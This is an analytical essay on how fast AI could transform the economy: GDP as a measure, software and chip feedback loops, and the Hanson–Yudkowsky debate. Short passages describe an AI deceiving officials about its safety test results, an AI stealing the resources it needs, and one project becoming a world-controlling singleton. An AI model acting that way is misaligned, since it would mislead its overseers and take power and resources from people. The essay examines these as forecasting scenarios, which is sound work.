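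For example, suppose one group of people buys only food and another only books. The food buyers have 80% of all income in the first year, and the book buyers have 80% in the second. If food output doubles in the first year and book output in the second, each doubling gets a weight of 80%, and real GDP roughly triples over the two years. If book output doubles first and food output second, each doubling gets a weight of 20%, and real GDP rises by only about a third. In both cases the economy ends up with twice as much food and twice as many books.

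This problem disappears only if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of their income on each good however rich they are. Economists call such preferences homothetic, and they are unrealistic, since a starving person spends a far larger share of their income on food than a billionaire does. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell concluded that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that it could be one that depends on history, like the work done on an object in physics.

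New goods can lower measured growth even when they make people better off. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. Food output keeps growing at 5%, but people soon have nearly all the food they want, so they spend a growing share of their money on quartets. GDP growth falls towards 1%, although everybody has as much food as before and music as well.

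Trammell thinks this could continue after full automation. Digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are already free and unlimited, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. If automated industry kept inventing goods that were slow to produce at first, spending could keep moving to them, and measured growth might stay modest while the output of every older good exploded. Automation could also speed up production of the new goods enough for GDP to explode, so the argument makes explosive GDP growth less certain but doesn't show that growth would be slow.

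Trammell gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human contact, will permanently prevent GDP growth from rising above ten times today's rate. Otherwise, he gives a 25% chance that growth will peak at no more than ten times today's rate, and a 25% chance that it will peak at over a trillion times today's rate. He therefore gives an even chance that GDP growth will never exceed about 30% a year. Doubling GDP in a year requires 100% growth, so he must put the chance of that below one half. He could put the chance of physical output doubling in a year much higher.

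### Decisive events before growth

GDP growth could also speed up too late to serve as a warning. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could easily come years before world output starts growing faster. He reasons that the abilities that let AI gain political or military power may differ from those that raise production, and may take effect sooner.

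For example, an AI as capable as a person might cost $10,000 for each hour of thinking. It would be far too expensive for most jobs, but a political faction could afford it as an adviser. To raise world output, companies would have to make AI cheap, design new products and build factories, but a dangerous AI might only need to convince officials that its safety tests had worked and that its critics were too cautious. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best systems secret, so those systems would change the balance of power without adding much to GDP.

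Kokotajlo compares this to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world output was still on roughly its old trend. Growth didn't pick up strongly until about 1850. He admits the analogy is far from perfect, but it shows that power can change hands across much of the world before global growth speeds up.

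Christiano was not convinced, because he expects AI to shorten product development so much that companies could deploy new systems, and speed up growth, in the months or years before much better systems exist. Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could come after growth speeds up, but his argument doesn't depend on a fixed order. If either could come years before the other, ordinary GDP growth is poor evidence that there is still time to act.

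### The case for keeping GDP

Kokotajlo would rather judge the speed of a takeoff by whether smaller failures give warning of larger ones, whether people recognise the danger, how varied the AI systems are, how many projects are competing, and how strange the world has become. He accepts that these criteria are imprecise, but prefers a vague definition of what matters to a precise one of something else. With these criteria, though, people could watch the same events and never agree on whether the world had become strange enough.

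GDP figures are public and cover nearly the whole economy, so forecasters can't later pick the one industry that supports their prediction. This let the forecasting site Metaculus turn Christiano's test into a question with a definite answer. To avoid disputes, forecasters would need to specify the exact series in advance, since even the IMF's growth rate for a single year depends on how it weights countries.

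GDP has also been a good guide to prosperity in the past. Trammell agrees that people are usually better off in countries with higher GDP, and that within a country, they are usually better off in years and decades when GDP is higher. He objects to using it to compare possible futures with very different technologies. He tentatively accepts that GDP growth might be a reasonable measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's spending reflects what they pay attention to. This perceived pace of change is close to what Christiano wanted to predict, since his main point was that the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already visibly changed.

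Other measures could cover some of what GDP misses. Trammell suggests energy use as a guide to how quickly civilisation is using up physical resources, and Binder already treats electricity as the best single indicator of industrial growth. Energy use would show an industrial boom that GDP missed because prices fell. Kokotajlo thinks the stock market value of the leading AI projects would give a better warning than GDP, because investors may respond before output does. But investors may also be wrong, and neither energy use nor stock market value shows how much the rest of the economy is producing.

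A doubling of GDP in a year would be more informative than slow growth. It would mean that production had grown enormously for goods that still made up a large share of spending. Slow growth could mean either that little had changed or that factories were doubling every year while people spent most of their money on other things.

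## How fast can AI capability grow, and how much does that depend on the wider economy?

AI capability can multiply many times over in a year without physical output or GDP doing the same. It helps to split the supply of machine intelligence into three factors:

supply = number of copies × speed × quality

Running more AI workers leaves fewer chips for running each one faster. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) assumes that a chip renting for $1 an hour does about 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of the usual estimate for the brain. Ten chips could then run one AI worker for $10 an hour. Ten million chips could run a million workers at human speed, or 100,000 at ten times human speed. More chips increase the total amount of work, and so does software that needs fewer operations for the same work. The quality of the work rises when developers train better models.

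According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled every year for the past five years because of better software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. If both trends held, a million AI workers would become about ten million in a year, without getting any better at their work.

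Quality is harder to measure. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmark tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues report estimates which imply that one extra ECI point is worth as much as 16% to 35% more copies. But these estimates combine two separate studies of different tasks and older models, so they are very rough.

Output can't keep up with this growth, because most production also needs physical things. In the growth model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited AI thinking would raise GDP only about fourfold if the stock of machines and the level of technology stayed the same. Thinking alone could therefore double the economy in a year in principle, though the model leaves out many of the delays in putting AI to use. Once GDP neared the fourfold limit, another tenfold increase in AI workers would add very little until the economy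 had more machines or better technology. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that without robots, an extra chip would eventually earn less than it cost to make.

### The software loop

If AI took over the research that improves AI software, better software would supply more researchers, who could improve the software further. In the idea production function, g_A = c · R^λ / A^β, let A now stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing yields. Research effort R is then proportional to computing power times A. With computing power fixed, and a new constant c, the growth rate of software efficiency is

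g_A = c · A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) expresses the same condition using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. In this equation, r equals λ/β. If r is above one, progress accelerates even without new chips.

Suppose that the first doubling after automation takes six months and that researchers don't get in one another's way (λ = 1). Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

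| Doubling of software efficiency | Time if r = 0.8 | Time if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 7.1 months | 5.3 months |
| Third | 8.5 months | 4.8 months |
| Fifth | 12 months | 3.8 months |
| Tenth | 29 months | 2.1 months |
| All ten | 12.3 years | 3.1 years |

Progress continues even when r is below one. Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold in either column, but they take four times as long in the first column. If r were 2, all ten would take about 20 months.

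Estimates of r fall on both sides of one. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI figures of about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a common method of optimisation. Better software also gives AI new abilities, which raises r, while a shortage of computing for experiments lowers it. After allowing for both, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Another review, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, gives a range of 0.5 to 2. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50%, ignoring regulation and other human obstacles. These estimates are less independent than they look because their authors overlap, and all of them use the record of human researchers to predict the progress machines would make.

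The total gain also depends on how soon the loop runs into limits. 80,000 Hours reports Davidson's March 2025 estimate that automated research would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and could fit as many as ten. If each year of progress triples the number of AI workers that the same chips can run, three years of progress would turn ten million workers into 270 million.

### How long each round takes

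These equations treat improvement as continuous, but real research happens in rounds. People or AIs must design a new system, train it and deploy it before it can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that it controls how explosive the growth can be.

If each round raises efficiency by 50% and takes three months, efficiency grows about fivefold in a year (1.5^4). If a round takes one month, it grows about 130-fold. In the continuous equation, efficiency reaches infinity at a definite date when r is above one. That can't happen with separate rounds unless they keep getting shorter, because only a limited number fit in a year, whatever the gain from each. Ord proves that efficiency could reach infinity only if the time per round fell towards zero fast enough to fit infinitely many rounds into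 a finite period.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how AI could speed up its own progress. If AIs do the research that makes computers faster, each doubling of computer speed also doubles how fast they think, so the next doubling takes half as long. But a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture, however fast its designers think.

Ord finds it very unlikely that generation times could come close to zero. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the program that organises its own work, but that program is only a small part of what makes it good at research. Better initial training takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI replaces human researchers, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit. Capability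 could still increase enormously on that path, but a year or two of rising growth rates would not show how far it would go.

In the equation above, A measures how much work AI can do with the available computing, not how intelligent it is. Ord points out that the equation therefore describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. A billion copies of a system that can't do a task may still be unable to do it. But AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, so he regards such models as something of a lower bound.

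### Loops through chips

AI could also improve chips. Research on chips has historically had much higher returns than research on software. Davidson and colleagues first estimate r at about 5, counting all spending on chip research as input, or about 3 if human thinking is 60% of that input. They double the figure because better chips also let developers train better models, then reduce it to about 4 because progress is getting harder. The estimate should be lower still because experts expect the current type of chip to reach fundamental limits, but Davidson and colleagues still think r is well above one.

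The long-run record supports a high figure. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors increased 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip increased a millionfold. That is nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. (80,000 Hours describes it as a fivefold increase, which understates its own figures.)

Making more chips is the slowest of these loops, because it requires factories, power stations and, for full automation, robots. Under full automation, factories produce their own workforce, so doubling the inputs doubles output and r starts at one. Better robot technology would raise r, and scarcer raw materials would lower it.

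| Loops in operation | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software only | 50% |
| Chip design only | 65% |
| Chip production only | 80% |
| Software and chip design | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

These are rough judgements by Davidson and colleagues, who assume that AI has already automated the work and that no government holds it back. 80,000 Hours expects the hardware and robot loops to take five to twenty years, compared with months for software. The loop most likely to accelerate therefore also depends most on ordinary construction.

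Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth can accelerate it together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, gives a general method for combining them, which Cunningham and colleagues use. Suppose a 1% increase in software quality raises yearly additions to software by 0.6% and to computing power by 0.5%, while a 1% increase in computing power raises yearly additions to computing power by 0.6% and to software by 0.5%. If only one of them fed back into itself, its growth rate would fall, because its yearly additions would rise by a smaller percentage than its stock. But if both increase by 1%, yearly additions to each rise by 1.1%, and growth speeds up. With more loops, growth speeds up if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these responses is above one.

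### Whether scarce compute would stop the software loop

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share the chips that a few thousand people use now, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

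The formula for weak links can be used to estimate how much this would matter. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computing for experiments makes up the other two-thirds, and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 0.5, even unlimited researchers could raise research effort by only 50%. At an elasticity of 0.8, they could raise it fivefold, and above one there would be no limit. The answer therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in wages and computing prices, but their results were inconclusive.

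A different problem is that new software may work well only with more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in initial training has reduced the computing needed by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles. If A then rises to a million, capability doesn't change at all, because the chips needed to exploit the better software don't exist.

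The reply is that researchers developed methods for large systems because they expected to have them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small systems, as university researchers already do. Better software can also reduce the compute some experiments need, so a fixed number of chips could run more of them. That would help much less if researchers had to test ideas on models near the largest possible size. Fixed compute therefore need not stop the loop, but this argument does not establish that progress would be fast enough to keep accelerating.

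Easy improvements may also run out. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared them with human programmers, whose work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on one small problem, so they are weak evidence about automated research in general.

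Weak links within AI training could also end a spurt of progress early. If training had two stages that each used half the computing, and AI could improve only one of them, overall efficiency could at most double.

### What current measurements show

Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to estimate whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. With chips and human staff fixed, they calculate that it would do so if

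return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

In a comparison of AI models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points. The return to research, r, is set at one because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each extra ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In an April 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said its staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

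The threshold depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. The return to research would then be 2.1 and the threshold only about 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. But the fourfold gain is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2% to 4% for each ECI point. Total research effort also rises by less than people's productivity, because research needs computing as well as people. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore seems unlikely to have begun by mid-2026, though the gain per point appears to be increasing.

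Other reports from AI companies point the same way but are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic says that the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that share may have been tiny at the start. Company reports also say that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

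METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI can complete, are also limited by the tasks used to measure them. Ord notes that these tasks take people at most 16 hours and that METR doesn't consider the current version suitable for measuring longer horizons. Even an infinite horizon would mean only that AI never failed at tasks of that kind. If a machine goes from one mistake every 10 hours to one every 1,000 hours, the time between mistakes grows a hundredfold, but the share of hours it completes without a mistake rises only from about 90% to 99.9%.

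The ECI has a similar problem of scale. Cunningham and colleagues define capability in their equations as the exponential of the index, so a rise of 16 points in the index is an almost nine-million-fold rise in capability. Neither figure measures how fast useful work grows. Chess ratings have the same ambiguity, since steady growth in a player's rating corresponds to exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent.

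AI may also improve faster at the skills that AI research needs than at those the wider economy needs. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is initially more likely in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI might become far better at making software efficient without becoming much better at running a hospital or repairing a power line.

### What AI needs from the rest of the economy

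AI has grown quickly partly because it has taken a growing share of the world's resources. Training compute has increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect, cheaper hardware multiplies compute by only about 1.3 a year. The remaining factor of 3 or more has to come from more spending, longer training runs or using a larger share of existing chips for training. The leading companies have also increased their staff two- to threefold a year.

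These trends can't continue for long in an economy that grows by 3% a year. An industry with $100 billion in revenue that tripled every year would exceed today's world output in less than seven years. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that AI research runs out of GDP to pay for it. Either AI would have to speed up economic growth, or its own inputs would have to grow more slowly.

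For now, better AI helps pay for its own inputs by attracting customers and investors. This loop can run through one company's revenue, long before AI has much effect on GDP. On the figures above, the software loop provides slightly more than half the strength needed for acceleration. If each ECI point also raised a company's budget by about 7%, and all its inputs grew in proportion, the additional training compute alone could make up the difference. Nobody has properly measured how much capability gains raise budgets. Investors provide much of the money, so budgets depend on AI's expected earnings as well as its current ones.

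Companies can't immediately turn money into computing power, because they need chip factories, electricity and permission to build data centres. In the United States, local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Most of the work in these supply chains takes place outside AI companies, so a shortage of electrical transformers or building permits could slow AI progress even if the software kept improving.

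AI also gets data from the world. Some researchers think most software progress has come from better data, such as filtered text and tasks written by experts. Others think new methods mostly let AI learn more from the same data. AI can generate large numbers of programming exercises and check the answers itself, but it can't easily learn how a factory behaves without records from a factory. Wider use of AI would produce more such records, which is another way economic growth could improve AI capability.

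If the rest of the economy stood still, so that AI companies received the same budget, electricity and number of new chips every year, the stock of chips would still grow for a while. The stock would start at about two years' worth of current production if production had been doubling every year. It would eventually reach five years' worth if chips last five years, or about two and a half times as many chips, provided there was enough electricity to run them. Better designs that existing factories could make would also increase computing power per chip, but designs that needed new factories could not be made until those factories were built.

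Software research could continue the longest. If AI had already automated it, companies wouldn't need more staff, and better software could keep increasing the number and quality of AI workers on the available chips. With r at 0.8 and a first doubling in six months, efficiency would still rise about thirtyfold in under four years. Progress would probably be greatest in programming, mathematics and other work that AI can check without outside data. Even this would require the economy to keep supplying electricity and replacement chips. If those supplies stopped, the number of AI workers would fall as the hardware wore out, however good the software had become.

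## Is intelligence a separate driver, or a name for what the whole economy can do?

AI companies depend on chips, electricity, data and customers from outside, which makes it hard to say how much of their progress is their own. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a version of this question in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky treats intelligence as a separate cause of growth, and thinks one project could improve it fast enough to overtake everybody else. Hanson thinks the word sums up many separate abilities, which improve together as an economy develops. He doubts that there could be a "local explosion", in which a project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources outgrows the rest of the world in a short time, perhaps weeks.

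### Changing the designer

Yudkowsky's case depends on distinguishing an ability from its products. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines optimisation power as the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could steer a game against Garry Kasparov towards positions that its program counted as wins. The paper defines intelligence as optimisation power that works efficiently in many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

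Engineers can produce complicated things that work much faster than natural selection can. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, that is about 768 generations. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Yudkowsky concludes that the pace of invention on Earth jumped when human designers appeared and could jump again if a better designer appeared.

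Since then, he argues, essentially the same brain has produced every technology. People grew richer through farming, science and computers, and invested the gains in more knowledge and better tools. But they could not enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite their neural circuits. An AI could do the equivalent of all three. Past growth rates therefore come from economies in which the brains designing the technology stayed essentially the same, and Yudkowsky expects growth to be far faster when that changes.

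Yudkowsky compares this to the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, but Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that they had observed this while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. Once the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the old relationship no longer held. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists had to model the causes of the pattern. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues that chips have improved at a steady pace because of what engineers did, so engineers who could think much faster should break the trend.

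Hanson distrusts such models because theories about the distant future are easy to invent and hard to check. He prefers the "outside view", a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. In experiments, people predicted when they would finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished the year before than by planning the shopping in detail. For AI, Hanson looks at earlier jumps in the growth rate, such as those that came with farming and industry. Yudkowsky replies that other people choose other comparisons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law, and one online critic used prophecies of a new world, none of which has come true. The outside view can't settle the question, because we would already have to know whether a change in the designer matters to pick the right comparison. But Yudkowsky concedes that his own model makes only vague predictions and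 gives no doubling time.

A better designer causes an explosion only if its improvements lead to enough further improvements soon enough. Yudkowsky also uses his comparison with a nuclear reactor to explain the timing. In the first reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942, the number of neutrons grew by a factor of 1.0006 in each generation and doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because the reaction could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that were released late, by the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same growth per generation on their own, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second.

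Improvements that an AI project can use at once, such as better software, correspond to prompt neutrons, and those that require new chip factories correspond to delayed neutrons. The explosion Yudkowsky expects must be able to run on prompt improvements alone, at least at first, because if it needs delayed ones it has to wait for the wider economy. His claim therefore depends on whether software progress can accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, which Davidson and colleagues consider about as likely as not. Even if it can, the explosion is local only if other projects can't do the same.

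### Modules and a general factor

Hanson defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. He thinks each task uses many modules, the parts of a brain or program that do particular jobs well. A system that performs well on a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so a much better system needs thousands of much better ones. In his view, a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons could not produce nearly that much innovation. He worked in AI research for nine years, until about 1994, and never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, while getting many details right mattered more.

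In a 2011 blog post, Hanson parodied the idea of an intelligence explosion by replacing "intelligence" with "betterness". Somebody discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to improve his health, his work and the theory itself. After a few rounds he is so much better at everything that he can take over the world. This sounds silly because we have no reason to think a good haircut and a good business share anything such a theory could describe. Hanson suspects the same is true of different mental skills.

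However, people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others. Scott Alexander, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Psychologists describe this tendency with a general factor, called g. Hanson replies that such a factor would appear even if every module varied independently, because different tasks share modules.

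A simple example shows that he is right. Suppose the mind has 100 equally important modules, and each task uses 72 of them, chosen at random. Two tasks then share about 52 modules, and the correlation between people's scores on them is 52/72, or 0.72. This matches the SAT figure, although the example includes no general ability. Making one module 10% better raises average performance by only 0.1%. Raising it by 10% would require making every module 10% better or doubling the quality of ten.

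The correlation could also come from shared causes, in which case one change could improve everything at once. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* lists health, schooling, brain size and the insulation around nerve fibres as likely causes of the differences between people, and the number of neurons as a major cause of the differences between species. Among people, the correlation with brain size is only about 0.2, so no single cause explains much of the differences between them.

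Alexander argues that a concept can be useful without referring to a single thing. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many claims about lifting, boxing and grip, which are nearly always true together. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no clear answer. A "strength explosion" would even be possible if somebody locked steroids in a box that only a strong person could open. The example shows only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, which is all Alexander claims. He cites writing and iodine supplements as historical cases of people using their intelligence to become more intelligent. Both spread across whole societies, as Hanson would expect.

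Large language models are better evidence than the human correlations. OpenAI trained large, general networks on huge amounts of text, whereas many researchers in the 2000s and 2010s had expected progress to come from experts on particular problems, such as linguists working on language and neuroscientists on vision. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and GPT-4 did better than its predecessors on both halves of the SAT. This fits what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the "bitter lesson", that systems that learn from more data with more computing power beat systems into which people try to build their own understanding.

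The same training process improved many of language models' skills together, which counts heavily against the idea that a broad system needs thousands of modules built by hand. It also means that a project can improve intelligence in general by improving that process. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson said that the key to intelligence was having many tools that are each less than fully general. He expected human-level AI to take at least another century, which now looks much too long. He also said that single innovations with a big effect on a system's performance could change his mind. Language models are at least a partial example, though their abilities grew over several generations as developers used more computing power.

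Other parts of Hanson's view have held up better. He wrote in 2014 that most software progress depends on cheaper hardware, which is close to Sutton's lesson. A trained network may also contain thousands of specialised modules that nobody designed. Training the models took text from millions of people and chips from a worldwide industry. Language models show that intelligence can be improved in one place, but the resources for doing so still come from many places, and several companies can buy them.

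### Outside tools and leaking gains

Hanson imagines someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry by himself and uses it to make everyone obey him. But industry needed thousands of inventions and operates in thousands of places. Hanson thinks that expecting one project to invent superintelligence is the same mistake. The comparison is a good warning against treating a system as an object, but a project can copy a finished program at almost no cost and run every copy itself, which it could not do with a steelworks.

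He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom describes a project whose AI first matches one adult with today's tools. It then passes a "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and finally it matches all of humanity combined. He calls this rise fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries, and he thinks a fast or moderate one is more likely. The first project to get through it could become a "singleton", a single power that controls the world. Bostrom summarises the process as

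rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After the crossover, the AI adds to its own optimisation power, so improvement speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

Hanson notes that the levels for one adult and for humanity stay flat in Bostrom's graph while the project shoots past them. This seems to assume that the project shares nothing and that everybody else's tools hardly improve. But other people are also trying to innovate, and software that helps write better software helps them too. If these feedback effects are as strong outside the project as inside it, the project doesn't gain on the world. It could keep its improvements secret, but then it couldn't make money by selling them.

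Outside help also makes recalcitrance hard to measure. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that falling computer prices don't necessarily show that hardware is getting easier to improve, because the industry has also put in more and more effort, and part of the fall comes from progress in other industries. A project that isolated itself might find improvement harder than those prices suggest.

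In the 2008 debate, Hanson looked for a case of a small team that tried to pull ahead by improving its own tools. The closest he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968, the team could demonstrate the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But it never became extraordinarily productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

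Yudkowsky argues that Engelbart failed mainly because his team's output was slow to feed back into its own work. The tools helped the staff but couldn't improve the minds that did most of the inventing. So the case is good evidence against a local explosion based on better office software, but much weaker evidence about AI that does the research itself.

Yudkowsky agrees that it matters whether advances leak to others. Our ancestors pulled far ahead of chimpanzees partly because their genes couldn't spread to chimpanzees. Countries, however, can copy one another's technology, which is why China was growing by about 8% a year when Australia was growing by 3%. Yudkowsky describes two extreme cases for AI.

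| | One project pulls far ahead | Projects stay close together |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | Few | Many |
| Research results | Mostly secret | Published or sold |
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to exchange them |
| Main source of an AI's improvement | Its own work | Work done elsewhere |
| Major breakthroughs | Turn a small lead into a huge one | Arrive gradually in many places |

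Yudkowsky expected something closer to the middle column, but he conceded that chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share their code. In the case of language models, Google researchers published the basic design, the transformer, in 2017, and other companies built on it, but leading companies now keep much of their research secret.

How much leaks help the followers depends on the speed of growth. If rivals copy each improvement after a fixed delay, then

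leader's advantage = 2^(delay / doubling time)

A leader six months ahead of its rivals is only 1.4 times as capable as they are if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Yudkowsky's most extreme example, which even he finds implausible, is a trick that produces superintelligence within five seconds of its discovery, before any rival would happen to find it too.

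Software efficiency has recently tripled roughly every year. At that rate, a six-month lead makes the leader's software only about 1.7 times as efficient as its rivals'. If automated research fitted three years of progress into one, the same lead would make it about 5 times as efficient. With ten years of progress in one, the upper end of Davidson's estimate, it would be 243 times as efficient. Hanson's argument about leaks is therefore convincing at the current pace, but it would be much weaker if research sped up that much and copying did not.

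Yudkowsky also thinks a project faces less competition than it seems. Seven billion human brains might do 10^26 operations a second in total, but very few people work on AI, and those who do spend years at school, need sleep and communicate slowly. On the same figures, 100,000 researchers who each work a quarter of the time would contribute 2.5 × 10^20 operations a second, 400,000 times less than the total for all human brains.

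This comparison leaves out the people who feed the researchers, make their equipment and pay their wages. The project's AI would also need a way to support itself. Yudkowsky replies that it could earn money using a small part of its computing power, or steal what it needed. If many similar AIs existed, they would compete for the paid work and push down its price. He thinks this wouldn't matter much if one project were already well ahead, but then he is assuming the lead that the argument is supposed to explain.

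### Two meanings of intelligence

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher sceptical of intelligence explosions, separates two meanings of "intelligence". It can mean individual cognitive abilities, roughly what IQ tests measure, or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon requires clever people, but also fuel, metal, launch sites and the skills of thousands of specialists. Cognitive ability is only part of the ability to achieve goals, and people disagree about how large a part.

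An argument fails if its evidence is about cognitive ability but its conclusion is about achieving goals. For example, somebody might show that an AI beats every person on every mental test, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and conclude that the AI could achieve more than humanity can. The tests measured only cognitive ability, so to reach that conclusion we would also need to know that cognitive ability is the main limit on what people can achieve.

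The statistician I. J. Good came close to this mistake in 1965, in the paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines, which he thought would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion. But people or machines still have to build and test a better design before it becomes a better machine. Good also compared his machine with any one person, whereas modern computers are the work of a vast number of people. His argument can still succeed if design is the main constraint on producing the next machine, but he doesn't show that design is the main constraint.

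Yudkowsky replies that definitions can't change what a machine can do. If a program rewrites itself for a week and then works out how to build advanced molecular machines, it is powerful whatever we call it. This is true, but the argument then depends on whether the program could take each of those steps, including the physical ones.

The importance of tools doesn't imply that better thinking would add little. Vinding describes a cognition-centred model, in which human thinking is by far the main limit on progress and machines that surpass it could double the economy within months or weeks. In the tool-centred model he prefers, thinking is one limit among many. Tools have helped make better tools for centuries, so self-improvement already happens across the whole economy, and he expects it to continue at roughly the current pace.

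Vinding cites historical evidence that human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, and that in some earlier populations they may even have been 15–20% larger than today's average. Meanwhile, output per person has risen about fiftyfold on the estimates he uses. He infers that the obstacles people overcame were mostly in their tools and culture.

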